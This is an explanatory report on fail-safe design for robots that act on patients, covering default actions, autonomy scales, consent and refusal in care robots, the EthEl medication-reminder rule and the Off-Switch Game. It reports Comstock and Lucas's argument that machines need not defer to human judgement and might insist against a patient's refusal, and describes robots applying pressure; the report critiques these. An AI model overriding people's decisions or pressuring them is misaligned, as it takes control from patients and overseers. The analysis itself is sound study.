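# Fail-safe design for AI systems that act on patients: deferring, asking for approval and default actions

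## What a fail-safe is when a machine acts on a patient

A fail-safe is a design that moves a machine to a less harmful condition when a part fails or when the machine lacks information it needs. For example, a railway signal returns to "stop" when its wire breaks. Hospitals have long relied on the same idea in ventilators, infusion pumps and radiotherapy machines. It becomes harder to apply as software takes over decisions that a nurse or doctor used to make at the bedside, because a machine can work perfectly and still have no information about whether the patient wants what it is about to do. This report covers systems that lift, turn, feed, operate on, shock or medicate people. Software that only advises a clinician poses a milder problem, since a person still decides whether to act on the advice.

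### A patient who does not reply

In February 2025, a humanoid robot called AIREC turned a man from his back onto his side by holding his knee and shoulder, as carers do to change a diaper or prevent bedsores. Reuters' *AI robots may hold key to nursing Japan's ageing population* (2025) described the robot as a 150 kg prototype. The demonstration took place in a laboratory at Waseda University in Tokyo, with a researcher present.

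Suppose a later model of the robot works nights in a nursing home. It is scheduled to turn a resident at three in the morning because she cannot turn herself and her skin breaks down easily. A speaker plays a message asking whether the robot may turn her now. None of the robot's components has failed, but she lies with her eyes open and says nothing. She may be half asleep, deaf on that side, angry, or having a stroke.

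There are three separate questions: what the resident wants, who may decide if she cannot, and what happens if nobody decides. Nurses have always had to deal with the first two. The third mostly needed no advance planning, because an unsure nurse would stay, look again, touch the resident's hand or fetch a colleague. With a robot, a designer has to decide months in advance what it will do in that case, for a patient the designer has never met.

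Law and medical ethics use three terms in settling who decides. Decision-making capacity is a patient's ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time, so the resident may well be able to decide about being turned but not about an operation. A surrogate is someone whom the law or the patient has authorized to decide for a patient who lacks capacity. An advance directive is a set of instructions that a patient gives while she has capacity, for a time when she has lost it. Legal systems differ on who may decide for a patient without capacity, and by what standard.

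The scene is still hypothetical, though parts of it exist. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) describes the humanoid robot AIREC lifting a medical mannequin from a hospital bed into a wheelchair with nobody intervening during the movement. Earlier humanoid systems had needed a carer for key steps. The mannequin weighed 15 kg, and the robot's motors limit it to about 35 kg, which is less than almost any adult weighs. The robot replayed movements that a learned controller had worked out in simulation, without correcting them as it went.

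Miller and colleagues prepared the controller for spasms and tremors by applying random forces of 300 to 500 newtons to the simulated patient's chest during training. The controller learned to carry the patient more tightly, with the body closer to the robot's torso. That is a sensible response to a spasm. But a patient who struggles because she wants to be put down also produces sudden forces, and a controller trained this way would probably grip her harder. The machine needs another way to detect her refusal, and it has to give that refusal priority over finishing the lift.

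### Safe states, default actions and deferral

A device's safe state is the condition it should reach after a fault. For a care robot, this could mean holding still, releasing the patient or withdrawing its arms. The default action is what the system does when it has no valid instruction or gets no answer. The system defers when it hands a decision to a person instead of acting on its own estimate.

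A robot that defers to a nurse when in doubt still needs default actions, because a call takes time and may go unanswered. Somebody has to choose what the robot does while it waits and what it does if no nurse comes.

A fail-safe machine usually stops, which leaves its job undone. Where stopping would do harm, engineers aim for a fail-operational design, which keeps a reduced function running after a fault. A driverless car, for example, would be a hazard if its computer simply cut out in the fast lane, so it needs enough working steering and braking to reach what the industry calls a minimal-risk condition, such as a halt at the roadside. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin, 2026) describes architectures that put the controller for this manoeuvre on its own small processor, so that it keeps running even if the main perception software stalls. The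 survey also notes that car makers work to separate standards for hardware that malfunctions and for systems that perform inadequately although every component works. The silent resident belongs in the second category, because a robot that checks only for broken parts would find no fault and carry on.

A car that has stopped out of traffic is nearly always acceptably safe, but no single state is as reliably safe for machines that act on patients. If a feeding device stops before the spoon reaches the mouth, the meal goes cold. A robot that loses power while holding a patient may drop or trap her, although it could have shut down harmlessly ten seconds earlier, before it touched her. Switching off a pacemaker can kill a patient whose heart hardly beats without it.

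Whether it is safe to turn a machine off depends on what the patient's body does without it, and how soon. A designer therefore needs to estimate the harm that would follow from stopping and the time before it would begin. That is also the time available to find someone to ask.

A default action that is harmless once can be harmful when repeated. If the robot does not turn the resident tonight because she did not answer, she probably comes to little harm. But if she is often silent and the robot leaves her alone each time, she will eventually get the bedsore that turning is meant to prevent. A designer who judges the default one night at a time will miss this.

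### Levels of autonomy

How often the machine needs a person depends on its level of autonomy, which is how much of the sensing, deciding and acting it does by itself. The usual scale comes from *Medical robotics*, a *Science Robotics* editorial by Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017). They noted that road vehicles had defined levels of automation but medical robots did not, and offered six levels as one possible framework.

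| Level | Division of work | Example from the editorial |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | The machine follows the user's commands | A surgical robot that a surgeon steers from a console |
| 1: robot assistance | A person keeps continuous control while the machine guides or steadies | A surgical robot with "virtual fixtures", software limits on where the instrument can go |
| 2: task autonomy | A person starts a specific task and the machine carries it out | The surgeon indicates where a running suture should go, and the robot sews it |
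| 3: conditional autonomy | The machine generates strategies, and a person selects or approves one | A powered leg prosthesis that senses the wearer's wish to move and adjusts by itself |
| 4: high autonomy | The machine makes medical decisions while a qualified doctor supervises | A "robotic resident" that operates under an attending surgeon |
| 5: full autonomy | The machine needs no human | A robotic surgeon able to do everything a general surgeon does |

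In 2017 Yang and colleagues called the robotic surgeon of Level 5 science fiction.

The level of autonomy matters for fail-safe design because it affects what a surgical robot does when no human responds. At Level 0, the robot does not move without a command. At Level 2, once the surgeon has approved, the robot keeps sewing unless somebody interrupts. At Level 3, the robot draws up a plan but waits for approval before starting. At Levels 4 and 5, it proceeds unless someone objects. The default therefore tends to shift from inaction to action as autonomy rises, and a designer who wants a different default has to build in a check.

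The scale's inventors warned that Level 3 means something quite different in a home-care robot than in a surgical one. The scale also combines several abilities into one number. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* summarises a technical report of the International Electrotechnical Commission that separates four functions: generating an option, selecting it, executing it and monitoring the result. A bone-cutting robot that drafts its own plan and carries it out performs two of these functions by itself, while the surgeon still selects the plan.

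Specialists disagree about how autonomous some machines already in use are. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, place laser eye surgery and robotic bone milling at Level 4, and pacemakers and implanted defibrillators at Level 5 "in all but name". Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, assigned a bone-milling robot to Level 3. Level 3 fits the original definition better, because Level 4 requires the machine to make medical decisions, and a mill that executes a plan approved by a surgeon is hardly doing that. Whatever their level, pacemakers sense, decide and act for years with no clinician in the loop, and medicine accepted them long ago for a very narrow range of decisions.

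### What is in use in 2026

Surgical robots get most of the attention but have advanced least in autonomy. Lee and colleagues screened nearly 38,000 records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, and found 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. They put 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. The Level 3 robots are the TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants; the iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0, which proposes a plan for a prostate biopsy and positions the needle guide; and the ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles for transplants. Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data, including all three at Level 3.

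These counts need one correction before they can be compared with others, because the scale that Lee and colleagues used starts at Level 1. It therefore puts console-driven robots in Level 1, while the 2017 editorial would put them in Level 0. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a January 2026 review, reports that most commercial systems have no autonomy at all, and the difference in scales explains why the two findings don't really conflict.

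In September 2026, surgeons still controlled operations in hospitals, according to Nordqvist's *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (2026). A surgeon also performed the first commercial operation in the United States with Medtronic's newly cleared Hugo system, a robot-assisted prostate removal in Cleveland (Medtronic, 2026). The August 2026 review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* found no human trials of surgery by robots that learn through trial and error. It also reports no Level 4 or 5 device in clinical use, but relies for this on the count that ends in 2023. Robots have operated more autonomously in the laboratory. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) lists one that joined sections of intestine in pigs and another that worked on gallbladder removal in pig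 tissue outside the body.

A robot's appearance is a poor guide to how autonomous it is. *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (Curl, 2026), a newspaper article from July 2026, explains that human surgeons steered the robots from a distance, despite its headline. The robots were therefore at Level 0, even though they had heads and arms.

Assistive robots help with moving, washing and eating, and most are much simpler than AIREC. At a showcase in Seoul in September 2026, developers presented a bed that automatically shifts the patient's posture to prevent pressure sores, a sliding transfer system for cramped homes and a portable feeding unit, according to The Korea Times' *Next-gen robots step in to assist Korea's elderly and disabled* (2026). The bed has no arms and doesn't talk, but it could reposition the silent resident, and what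 she wants would matter just as much.

Closed-loop devices, such as pacemakers, implanted defibrillators and insulin pumps that respond to a glucose sensor, measure the patient's body and adjust treatment by themselves. They are the machines that act most independently in everyday care. Some have a fallback mode, a simpler form of treatment that the device returns to when its automatic control becomes unreliable.

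Software that orders or renews treatment acts on patients without touching them, through the medicine they take. Utah began testing such a system, made by Doctronic, around the start of 2026. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the state waived rules that would have barred the system and that the FDA signalled it did not plan to intervene. The software may renew 190 common medicines for patients who already take them, and it passes uncertain cases to a physician. At the launch, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software renewed that class on its own.

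TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports five months of results. The software recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They judged 31% of the escalations overcautious. Their agreement is only modest evidence of safety because it does not show how the patients fared. A physician also reviewed every recommendation in this first phase, so the figures cannot show what would happen if an escalated renewal went unread and the patient ran out of tablets.

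### Two senses of "autonomy"

The word "autonomy" has so far described machines, but in medical ethics it usually means a patient's authority to decide what happens to her own body. *Into My Arms* uses the word in both senses, presenting an autonomous robot and arguing that such robots would restore autonomy to people who now can't get out of bed until a carer is free. The paper cites Henry Evans, who was left mute and quadriplegic by a stroke in 2002 and sees robots as the best hope of real independence for people as disabled as he is.

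For someone in his position, the robot's independence and his own control can increase together. A robot that needs no carer does more by itself, and he can get up when he likes because he gives the orders. If a nursing home sets the same robot's timetable, the robot's independence gives the resident no more say over her own body. It may give her less, since there is no longer a nurse in the room whom she could stop with a look.

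Yang's scale does not capture this, because it measures how much a human does but not which human does it. With a prosthetic leg, that human is the patient. With a surgical robot, it is the surgeon, and the patient, who is under anaesthetic, can have expressed her wishes only beforehand, if at all. The July 2026 review *Toward Autonomous Clinics* proposes a fuller description that includes who sets the goals, who approves high-risk actions, who can override the system and who remains accountable. But it measures human involvement by what clinicians do, from direct control down to supervision, so the patient's own wishes would have to be recorded separately. Reducing the machine's autonomy does not by itself protect the patient's, since a night nurse operating the robot with a joystick at Level 0 could also turn the resident without waiting for her answer.

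## Taking instructions and refusals from a patient who can give them

A nurse who is about to turn a patient usually says so, waits for a nod and stops if the patient objects. This is asking for consent, even if neither of them would call it that. A robot needs separate functions to announce the action, get agreement before contact, watch for a change of mind and stop on refusal. A designer could build a robot that turns patients without injuring them but has none of these functions.

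Suppose, then, that the resident in the nursing home is awake at three in the morning, understands the question and can answer it.

### From announcement to stop

The robot's announcement has to give the patient enough information to decide whether to agree. "I will turn you now" leaves out which way she will face, where the robot will hold her and how she can stop it. The announcement also has to come early enough for her to reply before the arm moves, because otherwise the robot is only warning her, not asking her.

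The patient's yes covers only the action the robot announced, not others such as straightening her nightdress, and it lasts only for a while. If the robot leaves to help someone else and comes back twenty minutes later, it should ask again.

Some people want the robot to ask even earlier, before it enters their room. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, interviewed people at a nursing home about a planned robot that would fetch residents for therapy sessions. One resident thought it was enough for the robot to knock, come in and explain why it was there. Another said it should not enter without permission. No single setting suits both, so the robot needs a record of each resident's preference.

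The patient may also withdraw her agreement halfway through a movement, because her shoulder hurts or she needs the toilet. Which signals she can use depends on her position. Once the robot has turned her onto her side, the pillow may muffle her voice and hide her eyes from the camera, and she may be lying on the hand that holds the stop button. Designers should check, for each patient, that at least one stop signal works in every position the movement passes through.

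Designers can easily block a patient's signal without meaning to. *Assist-As-Needed* (Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues, 2025) describes a humanoid robot with a tablet on its chest that helps people with dementia find and take their pills. Its microphone records only after the user presses a button on the tablet. This spares people from being listened to all the time, and it does little harm because the robot only talks and points. If a robot that lifts people worked the same way, nobody could stop it by shouting.

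When the resident refuses, the robot should stop before asking why. "Stop" may mean that it hurts, that she wants ten more minutes or that she does not want to turn over at all tonight, and a robot that asks first keeps moving her in the meantime. The arm's next movement depends on its position, since letting go halfway through a turn could drop her. The robot needs her agreement again before it continues, and it should not treat silence as agreement.

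### People who cannot easily speak or move

The people who could benefit most from a care robot are often the least able to give it spoken commands. Designers can give them other inputs, but each can miss or misread what the person wants. A switch gives a clear signal and needs only one muscle that the person controls, but a spasm can press it, and the person cannot reach it if their hand has slipped away. An eye tracker suits people who can move little besides their eyes, though people also look at things they don't want. Nodding and shaking the head are natural ways to say yes and no, but a tremor can resemble either. A feeding robot can treat an open mouth as a request for food, but people also open their mouths to talk, cough and yawn.

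Feeding robots provide some evidence about how often a patient's signals fail. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), a robot helped eight people with motor impairments eat yoghurt and succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts. The one failure happened because a participant accidentally clicked the stop button. Henry Evans, who is quadriplegic, also fed himself with the robot at home and succeeded in every trial.

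That single failure counts against the robot, although the stop button worked as it should. The accident meant one missed mouthful of yoghurt. Ignoring a deliberate click would have been much worse, because a spoon would have gone towards the mouth of someone who did not want it. The robot should therefore require a clear, deliberate signal to start and should stop at anything that might be a refusal. An engineer who tunes the robot for its success rate will be tempted to do the opposite, because every false stop lowers the rate, while a bite that the person tried to refuse may count as a success.

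A stop function can be too sensitive. If a patient's tremor triggers it at every second bite, she will not finish her lunch, and a carer will eventually turn it off. The designer has to adjust the threshold for each person, and a second signal of a different kind helps when the first is unreliable.

Other researchers have tried to predict when a person wants the next bite, so that she does not have to signal every time. *NRI Collaborative Research Robot Assisted Feeding* reports that users preferred a robot with learned timing to one that fed them at fixed intervals or whenever it detected an open mouth. *WAFFLE* (2025) describes a system that predicts the timing from wearable sensors that pick up head movements, chewing and talking. In a test with fifteen participants without motor impairments, it did as well as or better than the comparison methods on feeling of control and workload, and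 most participants preferred it.

Only two people with motor impairments used the system, at home and with a different robot arm. Prediction is probably hardest for people whose head movements are very slight or involuntary, and two participants are too few to show whether it works for this group.

An accurate prediction is a good reason to offer food, but it is not consent. When the robot holds the spoon in front of the person's lips, she accepts by leaning forward or refuses by staying where she is. Some people cannot lean forward, and the same project is also working on robots that place food inside the mouth. Such a robot moves past the point at which most people make their final decision about a mouthful, so the person needs another way to signal whether she accepts the food.

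### How much control users want

Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, explored what people with mobility impairments want from a feeding robot. The paper lists differences in users' preferences among the main reasons autonomous feeding is hard in the real world, along with differences in impairment and the robot's errors. A designer therefore cannot choose one level of autonomy that suits everybody.

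People can accept more help from a machine without feeling that they have lost control. The eight participants in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* rated their independence at 3.25 out of 5 with their current way of eating and 4.5 with the robot. Their comfort ratings rose from 2.88 to 4.75. These ratings are impressions from a trial with a new device.

It seems to matter who gave the machine its instructions. *Preserving Sense of Agency* asked participants to rate their sense of agency, roughly the feeling of being the one who acts, for robots at four levels of autonomy. Their ratings depended mainly on whether the robot acted by itself and whether a third party was involved in programming or operating it. Participants largely kept their sense of agency when they had programmed the robot themselves, even though it then acted autonomously. But for risky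 tasks, such as making a snack for a child with allergies, they preferred robots that gave them more control. The study covered household tasks, though lifting or feeding a person would presumably count as risky too.

*Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes FEAST, a feeding system that lets users give standing instructions. They say or type what they would like, and a large language model converts the request into changes to the robot's behaviour tree, the branching plan that determines its next step. They can also make up their own gestures to control the robot. An occupational therapist who had not used the system before was able to personalise it, which is encouraging but is little evidence of how a patient would manage alone.

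A user of such a system might well say that she is tired of confirming every bite. She can choose to stop, and the robot can then act on her standing consent. But the stop signal should keep working even if she asks to remove it, because she cannot foresee every bite she will want to refuse, and the signal does not burden her on days when she does not use it.

In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) showed four people in their seventies and eighties videos of robotic furniture, a cabinet with automatic drawers and a cart that carries things around the house, and discussed how they would want to use it. The participants often asked for explicit confirmation before a drawer closed or the cart moved, chiefly to avoid surprises and injuries. One wanted to adjust the speed of the drawers to avoid being startled, and another wanted the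 cart to announce in advance how it would move.

But all four wanted the cart to come without being asked when their hands were full, and two wanted the medicine drawer to open, with a spoken reminder, when a dose was due. One participant would let the cart approach unasked to carry things, but wanted it to come as a chair only on request.

The four participants wanted the machine to ask before making a movement that could startle or hurt them, and to proceed without asking when having to answer would be a nuisance. Being turned in bed clearly belongs in the first group. These answers can't establish what older people in general want, because only four people took part, and they watched videos rather than being touched by any of the machines.

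### When the patient asks for something harmful

Asking for a patient's approval does not help when the patient wants something that could harm them. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll by the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank, about two fictional patients. Emma is a 68-year-old alcoholic who is too frail to fetch things for herself. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking, but she orders her care robot to bring her a drink. Jack is 42 and severely obese, cannot move his right side because of a stroke, and wants junk food.

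The poll drew 325 responses. If the patient owned the robot, more than three quarters of respondents thought it should obey at least some of the time. If someone else owned it, fewer than half did. Almost half of those who wanted the robot always to obey a patient who owned it switched to "never" when the owner was someone else. When asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly.

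Ownership is an odd basis for deciding whether the robot should bring Emma a drink. The drink does her the same harm whoever paid for the robot, and lending her a robot does not give a hospital a say over what she drinks. The respondents may have been thinking of what she had agreed to. If she accepted the hospital's robot knowing that it would not bring alcohol, its refusal carries out an arrangement she made, which is not true if her daughter changed the settings without telling her. The poll did not distinguish between these cases, and its results do not show what patients in particular think.

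The poll also concerns a fairly mild kind of disobedience, in which the robot does not fetch Emma a whisky. People may accept that and still be appalled by a robot that interfered with her body, for example by putting a pill in her mouth after she had refused it. Even not fetching the whisky affects Emma more than it would someone who could walk to the cupboard, because she cannot get the drink herself.

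### A rule for refused medication

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson tried to derive a rule for such conflicts and put it in a robot, as they explain in a chapter of van Rysewyk and Pontier's *Machine Medical Ethics* (2015). Their system, EthEl, reminds older people to take their medicine and can report a refusal to an overseer, usually a physician.

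The Andersons began with a familiar dilemma that a health worker faces when a competent adult rejects the treatment the worker recommended. The worker can accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice: to avoid harm (nonmaleficence), to do good (beneficence) and to respect the patient's autonomy. The Andersons treat these as *prima facie* duties, a concept from the philosopher W. D. Ross, which means that each holds unless another outweighs it in the case at hand. Ross's theory has no procedure for working out which duty prevails, so the Andersons used a computer program to look for one.

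Each action receives a score for each duty, from +2 if it fully satisfies the duty to −2 if it severely violates it. The Andersons excluded −2 for autonomy because they would not force a patient to take treatment, and trying again to persuade her is only a minimal violation. The program then subtracts one action's score from the other's for each duty. With three duties and two actions, there are 18 possible cases.

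Ethicists supplied the right answers for four of the 18 cases. The Andersons entered these as correct examples and their reverses as incorrect ones. The program started from the most general hypothesis, that every action is preferable to every other, and narrowed it until it fitted all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. This technique is called inductive logic programming. The resulting rule also gave the right answer in the 14 cases the program had not seen.

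Under the rule, a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good. In such cases, a small harm is enough to justify a challenge, but a small lost benefit is not.

EthEl applies the rule first to decide whether to remind the patient and again, if she refuses, to decide whether to notify the overseer. *Robot Be Good*, an article by the Andersons in Scientific American, lists what the overseer enters beforehand: the time of the dose, the greatest harm missing it could cause, how long that harm would take to occur, the greatest benefit of taking it and how long until that benefit is lost. The scores change over time until reminding the patient becomes preferable to staying quiet. EthEl notifies the overseer only when the patient could come to harm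 or lose considerable benefit. In one version, a small humanoid robot called Nao walks to the patient, brings the medicine, talks with her and reports a refusal by e-mail.

In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* (2015), the philosophers Comstock and Lucas give the example of Edith, a patient who is an hour late with her medicine and could wait at least another hour without harm. Scored on harm, good and autonomy, in that order, reminding her gets (0, 0, −1), because she may find it mildly disrespectful. Not reminding her gets (0, 0, +2), so EthEl does not remind her.

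Now suppose that hours have passed, Edith has refused again and serious harm is close. Comstock and Lucas score a reminder at this stage as (+2, +2, −1). The table below uses the same scores for notifying the overseer and adds plausible ones for keeping quiet.

| Action | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the overseer | +2 | +2 | −1 | +3 |
| Do not notify | −2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
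| Difference | +4 | +4 | −3 | +5 |

Comstock and Lucas add up the scores, and by that method EthEl notifies the overseer. The Andersons' program instead compares the difference for each duty with the learned rule, so a large gain on one duty does not automatically make up for a loss on another. If a fever has confused Edith, the rule supports notifying the overseer. If she has thought about her decision and understands what will happen, the rule gives no ground for challenging it, however high the total. The two methods can therefore disagree about a patient who fully understands what she is refusing, even when they use identical scores.

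The Andersons have not always stated the rule in the same way. In *Robot Be Good* they assume an adult, competent patient and leave out the condition that her refusal is not fully autonomous. The robot should then challenge her whenever it would otherwise fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect her welfare. But competence requires less than full autonomy as the chapter defines it. A fully autonomous decision must be intentional, well enough informed, and sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain, the effects of medication and irrational fears. A competent patient can temporarily fail to meet these requirements. Under the shorter rule, the robot would challenge her even if she met them all.

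In practice the difference may disappear, because the inputs that the Andersons list describe only the drug and the time. They don't describe Edith's understanding, pain or fears, so the robot, EthEl, can't tell a considered refusal from a confused one. It effectively works as a timer, though there are good arguments for how it is set.

The Andersons also need to better justify the step from persuading the patient to notifying the overseer. They treat notifying as equivalent to trying again because both involve the same three duties. But a second attempt at persuasion stays between the patient and the person at her bedside, while an e-mail tells a third person something she may have wanted to keep private. The rule's 14 correct answers in testing show that it reproduces ethicists' judgements in cases the Andersons described in advance, but not how patients would fare. The Andersons would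 not let machines decide autonomously where ethicists disagree.

### Overriding a refusal

Comstock and Lucas argue for going further. They hold that people and machines have one overriding duty, to bring about good enough consequences for everyone's expected welfare. They reject adding a duty for machines always to defer to human judgement, because prejudice and bias affect that judgement. On this view, a robot that could reliably foresee how ill Edith will be tonight might help her by insisting. The argument is most persuasive when a refusal rests on a simple mistake, for example if she thinks she has already taken the pill.

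The usual objection is that this is paternalism, interference with a person's choice for her own good. Edith may be refusing a diuretic because she is going to her brother's funeral and does not want to keep leaving to use the toilet, which the robot does not know. She may reasonably care about more than her happiness over the next few hours, however accurately someone measures it. The argument from bias also applies to the physician who enters the figures for harm and benefit, since the physician is human too.

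If Edith has forgotten this morning's refill or misread the label, the robot can tell her so, and she can change her mind. This addresses the best argument for overriding her while leaving the decision to her. If she cannot take in the explanation, she may lack capacity for this decision, and a person, not the robot, should assess that.

The Andersons' condition of full autonomy protects patients less than it first appears to. Many nursing-home residents are in pain, take medicines that affect their thinking or depend on people they don't want to annoy. The protection depends heavily on how the designer interprets "sufficiently" free of such influences. A strict interpretation would leave very few residents whose refusals the robot had to respect.

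Zhong and Schmiedel's study is a better guide to opinion inside a care home than the online poll. Zhong and Schmiedel spoke to 23 people: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. If a resident refused to go to therapy, all five groups put her autonomy before the care that others thought good for her. Every group except the residents wanted the robot to motivate her before accepting the refusal, and one relative said the robot "should motivate but not decide".

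The caregivers made an exception for safety. Some residents want to walk back from therapy alone but cannot judge the danger, and one caregiver said that safety should come first in such cases. In earlier focus groups summarised by Zhong and Schmiedel, older people, family carers and professional carers also put autonomy first except where safety was at risk.

It is unclear how far this agreement would extend. Five residents of one home cannot represent all residents. Missing a therapy session also seldom does lasting damage, and the interviews did not cover a resident who refuses insulin. The exception for safety could also grow until little remained of the principle, since almost every task in a nursing home has some safety reason, including turning the resident at three in the morning. Staff who want to keep the exception narrow would need to say how serious and imminent a danger must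 be, and accept that some residents will take risks that the staff would not.

### From encouragement to pressure

A robot has several options between obeying a patient and overriding her that don't require touching her. If the resident doesn't want to turn over, it can come back in half an hour, which carries little risk if her skin can tolerate the wait. It can explain that she has been lying on the same side for hours, or offer a smaller tilt instead of a full turn. It can also notify a nurse, and should tell the resident that it is doing so.

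One respondent to the Open Roboethics poll proposed a mode in which the robot refuses once or twice and then obeys. Another wanted the patient and the doctor to program the robot together. The second idea is better because it lets the patient decide in advance how much persuasion she will accept. She might allow three reminders about her heart tablets and none about her vitamins.

Staff use their judgement to decide when to accept a resident's refusal. A therapist told Zhong and Schmiedel that she and her colleagues always try to motivate a resident at least twice, then judge whether a couple more sentences might help. She doubted that a robot could recognise the nuances. A robot that cannot recognise them needs a cruder safeguard, such as a fixed limit on attempts.

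Without a limit, a machine can easily keep repeating a reminder. In Comstock and Lucas's account of EthEl, Edith gets 24 reminders, one every five minutes for two hours. A person interrupted that often may take the pill just to make the reminders stop, yet the autonomy score for reminding Edith stays at −1 from the early stage to the late one. The Andersons acknowledge in *Robot Be Good* that reminding a patient too often can violate her autonomy, but scores that treat each reminder separately cannot capture this.

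GenEth, a later program by the Andersons, suggests a fix. It presents example cases to an ethicist and checks the verdicts for contradictions. If the ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, the program needs either a new morally relevant feature or a finer scale. The first and twenty-fourth reminders would make a good pair to test. An ethicist would probably accept the first and object to the twenty-fourth, and the program would then have to account for how often the robot had already reminded the patient.

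Encouragement helps the patient decide, for example by giving her a fact she had missed, an alternative or more time. Pressure makes refusal tiring or embarrassing, or attaches a penalty to it. A robot could apply pressure politely, by withholding the television remote until she has swallowed the tablet or by saying that the nurse will be disappointed. Even one reminder of that sort is too many, so the number of reminders alone is not enough to distinguish encouragement from pressure.

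The way a robot presents itself can put unintended pressure on patients. One resident in Zhong and Schmiedel's study would rather return from therapy alone so as not to "burden" the robot too much. Someone who worries about tiring out a machine may also take a pill to please it. Some relatives in the same study wanted the robot to show some authority, politely, because residents might not follow it otherwise. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 248 publications, some of which describe a particular risk of deception when robots resemble people or animals and patients have dementia. A robot that sounds hurt by a refusal exploits this confusion, even if its medical advice is good.

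How developers measure success matters too. In *Assist-As-Needed*, the robot asks the user to confirm each step and repeats or rephrases the instruction if the user doesn't answer. Its prompts for reluctant users are meant to motivate them to finish. Gangaraju and colleagues measure adherence by whether the user completes the task, but they also ask about perceived autonomy, which is a useful check. Their first participants were healthy adults and people involved in dementia care, and trials with patients are to follow.

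If developers judge a robot only by whether it completes its tasks, a patient who gives in counts the same as one who agrees, and a patient's refusal counts as the robot's failure even when she has a good reason. Developers could record an accepted refusal as a separate outcome. A nurse could then see that a resident had refused to be turned four nights in a row and talk to her before she developed a pressure sore.

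## Deciding when to ask and when to act

Every question burdens the patient, even when she can answer it easily. A robot may have to wake her to ask whether it can turn her in bed. If it also asks before straightening each pillow, she will get little sleep and will soon say yes without listening. But a robot that never asks will eventually turn her onto a painful hip. The robot can use decision theory to compare these risks by calculating how much her answer would improve its choice.

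### What an answer is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple game to study when a robot has reason to let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person, U, is uncertain. It can act at once, switch itself off, which has value zero, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it. The robot's only goal is the person's benefit, so it has no separate interest in carrying out the action.

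Suppose the resident has given standing permission for the robot to turn her at night. A turn usually does her good, which we score as +10. But she may have hurt her hip since the evening, in which case the turn would be very painful, which we score as −30. The robot estimates a probability of 0.8 that the turn will do her good and 0.2 that it will be painful.

Turning her without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, slightly better than leaving her alone. If the robot asks and she always answers correctly, it turns her only when that is good for her, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The extra 6 points come from the painful turns that her answer prevents.

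Acting is worth E[U], the average of U, and asking is worth E[max(U, 0)], the average with every negative value replaced by zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if asking has no downside of its own and the answer is correct, asking is worth at least as much as acting or doing nothing, and strictly more whenever U could be either positive or negative. This holds even for a robot that is 99% confident, although it then gains less from the answer.

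If asking the patient has a downside, the robot should ask only within a certain range of risk. Let p be the probability that turning her would be painful. Up to p = 0.25, a robot that could not ask would turn her, so her answer is worth 30p points because it prevents painful turns. Above that, the robot would leave her alone, so her answer is worth 10(1 − p) points because it allows good turns that she would otherwise miss. If waking her subtracts 2 points, the robot should ask when p is between about 7% and 80%. If the injury could subtract 300 points instead of 30, the robot should ask even when p is 1%.

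The game leaves out the value of asking permission, which matters a great deal in care. It gives a turn the same value whether or not anybody asked the patient, but she may resent being moved without permission even if she would have agreed. The calculation therefore cannot justify skipping consent, but it can help with questions that her consent leaves open, such as whether to wake her tonight for a turn she has already allowed.

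### Late, missing and wrong answers

If the resident replies only half the time, for reasons unrelated to her hip, and the robot turns her when she doesn't, asking is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. If she always replies but one answer in ten is wrong, the robot misses some good turns and makes some painful ones, so asking is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 30 = 6.6.

The table also includes the drawbacks of asking. Waking her counts as 2 points against asking, and each minute the robot waits counts as another half point because other residents also need turning. The last column shows how long the robot can wait before asking is no better than turning her at once.

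| Her answers | Value of asking before costs | Gain over acting at once | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always come, always right | 8 | 6 | 8 minutes |
| Always come, one in ten wrong | 6.6 | 4.6 | about 5 minutes |
| Come half the time, always right | 5 | 3 | 2 minutes |
| Come half the time, one in ten wrong | 4.3 | 2.3 | about 36 seconds |

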